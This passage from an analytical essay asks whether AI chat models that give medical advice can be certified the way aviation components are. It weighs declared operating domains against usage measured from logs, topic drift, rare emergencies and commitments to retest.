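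Users may be unable to follow a limit such as "do not rely on the model in an emergency". A pilot can usually tell whether it is dark, but a person with a headache may not know whether it is an emergency, and may be asking the model for that reason. The developer could instead have the model send urgent cases to a doctor, but that limit would depend on the same judgement that is being tested. In the Oxford study, that judgement could change with small differences in a user's wording.

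Open-ended use makes AI hard to certify, whatever the underlying technology. According to mefby, EASA's latest draft excludes AI that could do any job from what can currently be certified, but cautiously allows large language models for specific functions, with strict limits on how critical those functions may be. An airline could seek approval for a model that summarises maintenance records, even if the same model answers medical questions elsewhere.

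The EU Code may not require any test of the medical advice. Its drafters describe systemic risks as specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. Bad advice about headaches may not qualify, because much weaker models give it too. A provider could probably follow the whole chapter without measuring how often its model tells people with an emergency to rest.

### Whether measured usage can replace a declared domain

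A developer that can't declare a domain can still measure one from its logs, which show which health questions people ask, how they phrase them and what they leave out. A declared domain could easily miss these details. In the Oxford study, for example, users' first messages often left out information that the model needed. Deployment Simulation would include such omissions automatically.

Use may also change slowly enough for recent measurements to remain useful. About 19% of ChatGPT use changed topic in the year to July 2025. If each topic had a fixed failure rate between 1% and 6%, a shift of that size could change the overall rate by at most 0.95 percentage points, or less than 0.1 points a month at a steady pace. For common failures, a developer could therefore use last month's data with little error from the change of topics.

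This calculation leaves out changes within topics, which a new release can cause. If a model gains the ability to read scans, users will ask it questions that appear in no earlier conversation, and they may bring it more serious problems because it seems more competent. In aviation, a change of this kind would take the component outside its declared domain, and the manufacturer would need new evidence before allowing the new use. A chat developer may learn of the change only from its logs, after the model has advised users.

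Rare emergencies are an even bigger problem for measured usage. Suppose one message in a million describes the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, that would be 2,600 messages a day. Finding 700 examples by random sampling would require checking about 700 million messages. Doctors could write 700 test cases without reading any logs, because they already know these symptoms are dangerous.

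A developer can therefore use recent usage data, instead of a declared domain, to decide what proportion of a test each kind of request should make up. A declared domain also limits how a system may be used, which usage data can't do, because people can make requests tomorrow that didn't appear in last month's sample. The developer also needs people who know the subject to identify which rare cases should have their own tests, since usage data don't show this.

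A developer could come closer to aviation practice by announcing in advance which changes in use would lead it to test again. It might promise new medical tests if health questions doubled their share of traffic, or before it connected the model to patients' records. With the first promise, people would already be asking the additional health questions while the developer prepared the tests. The Code's rule on updates could support such promises, but it leaves the thresholds to the provider.
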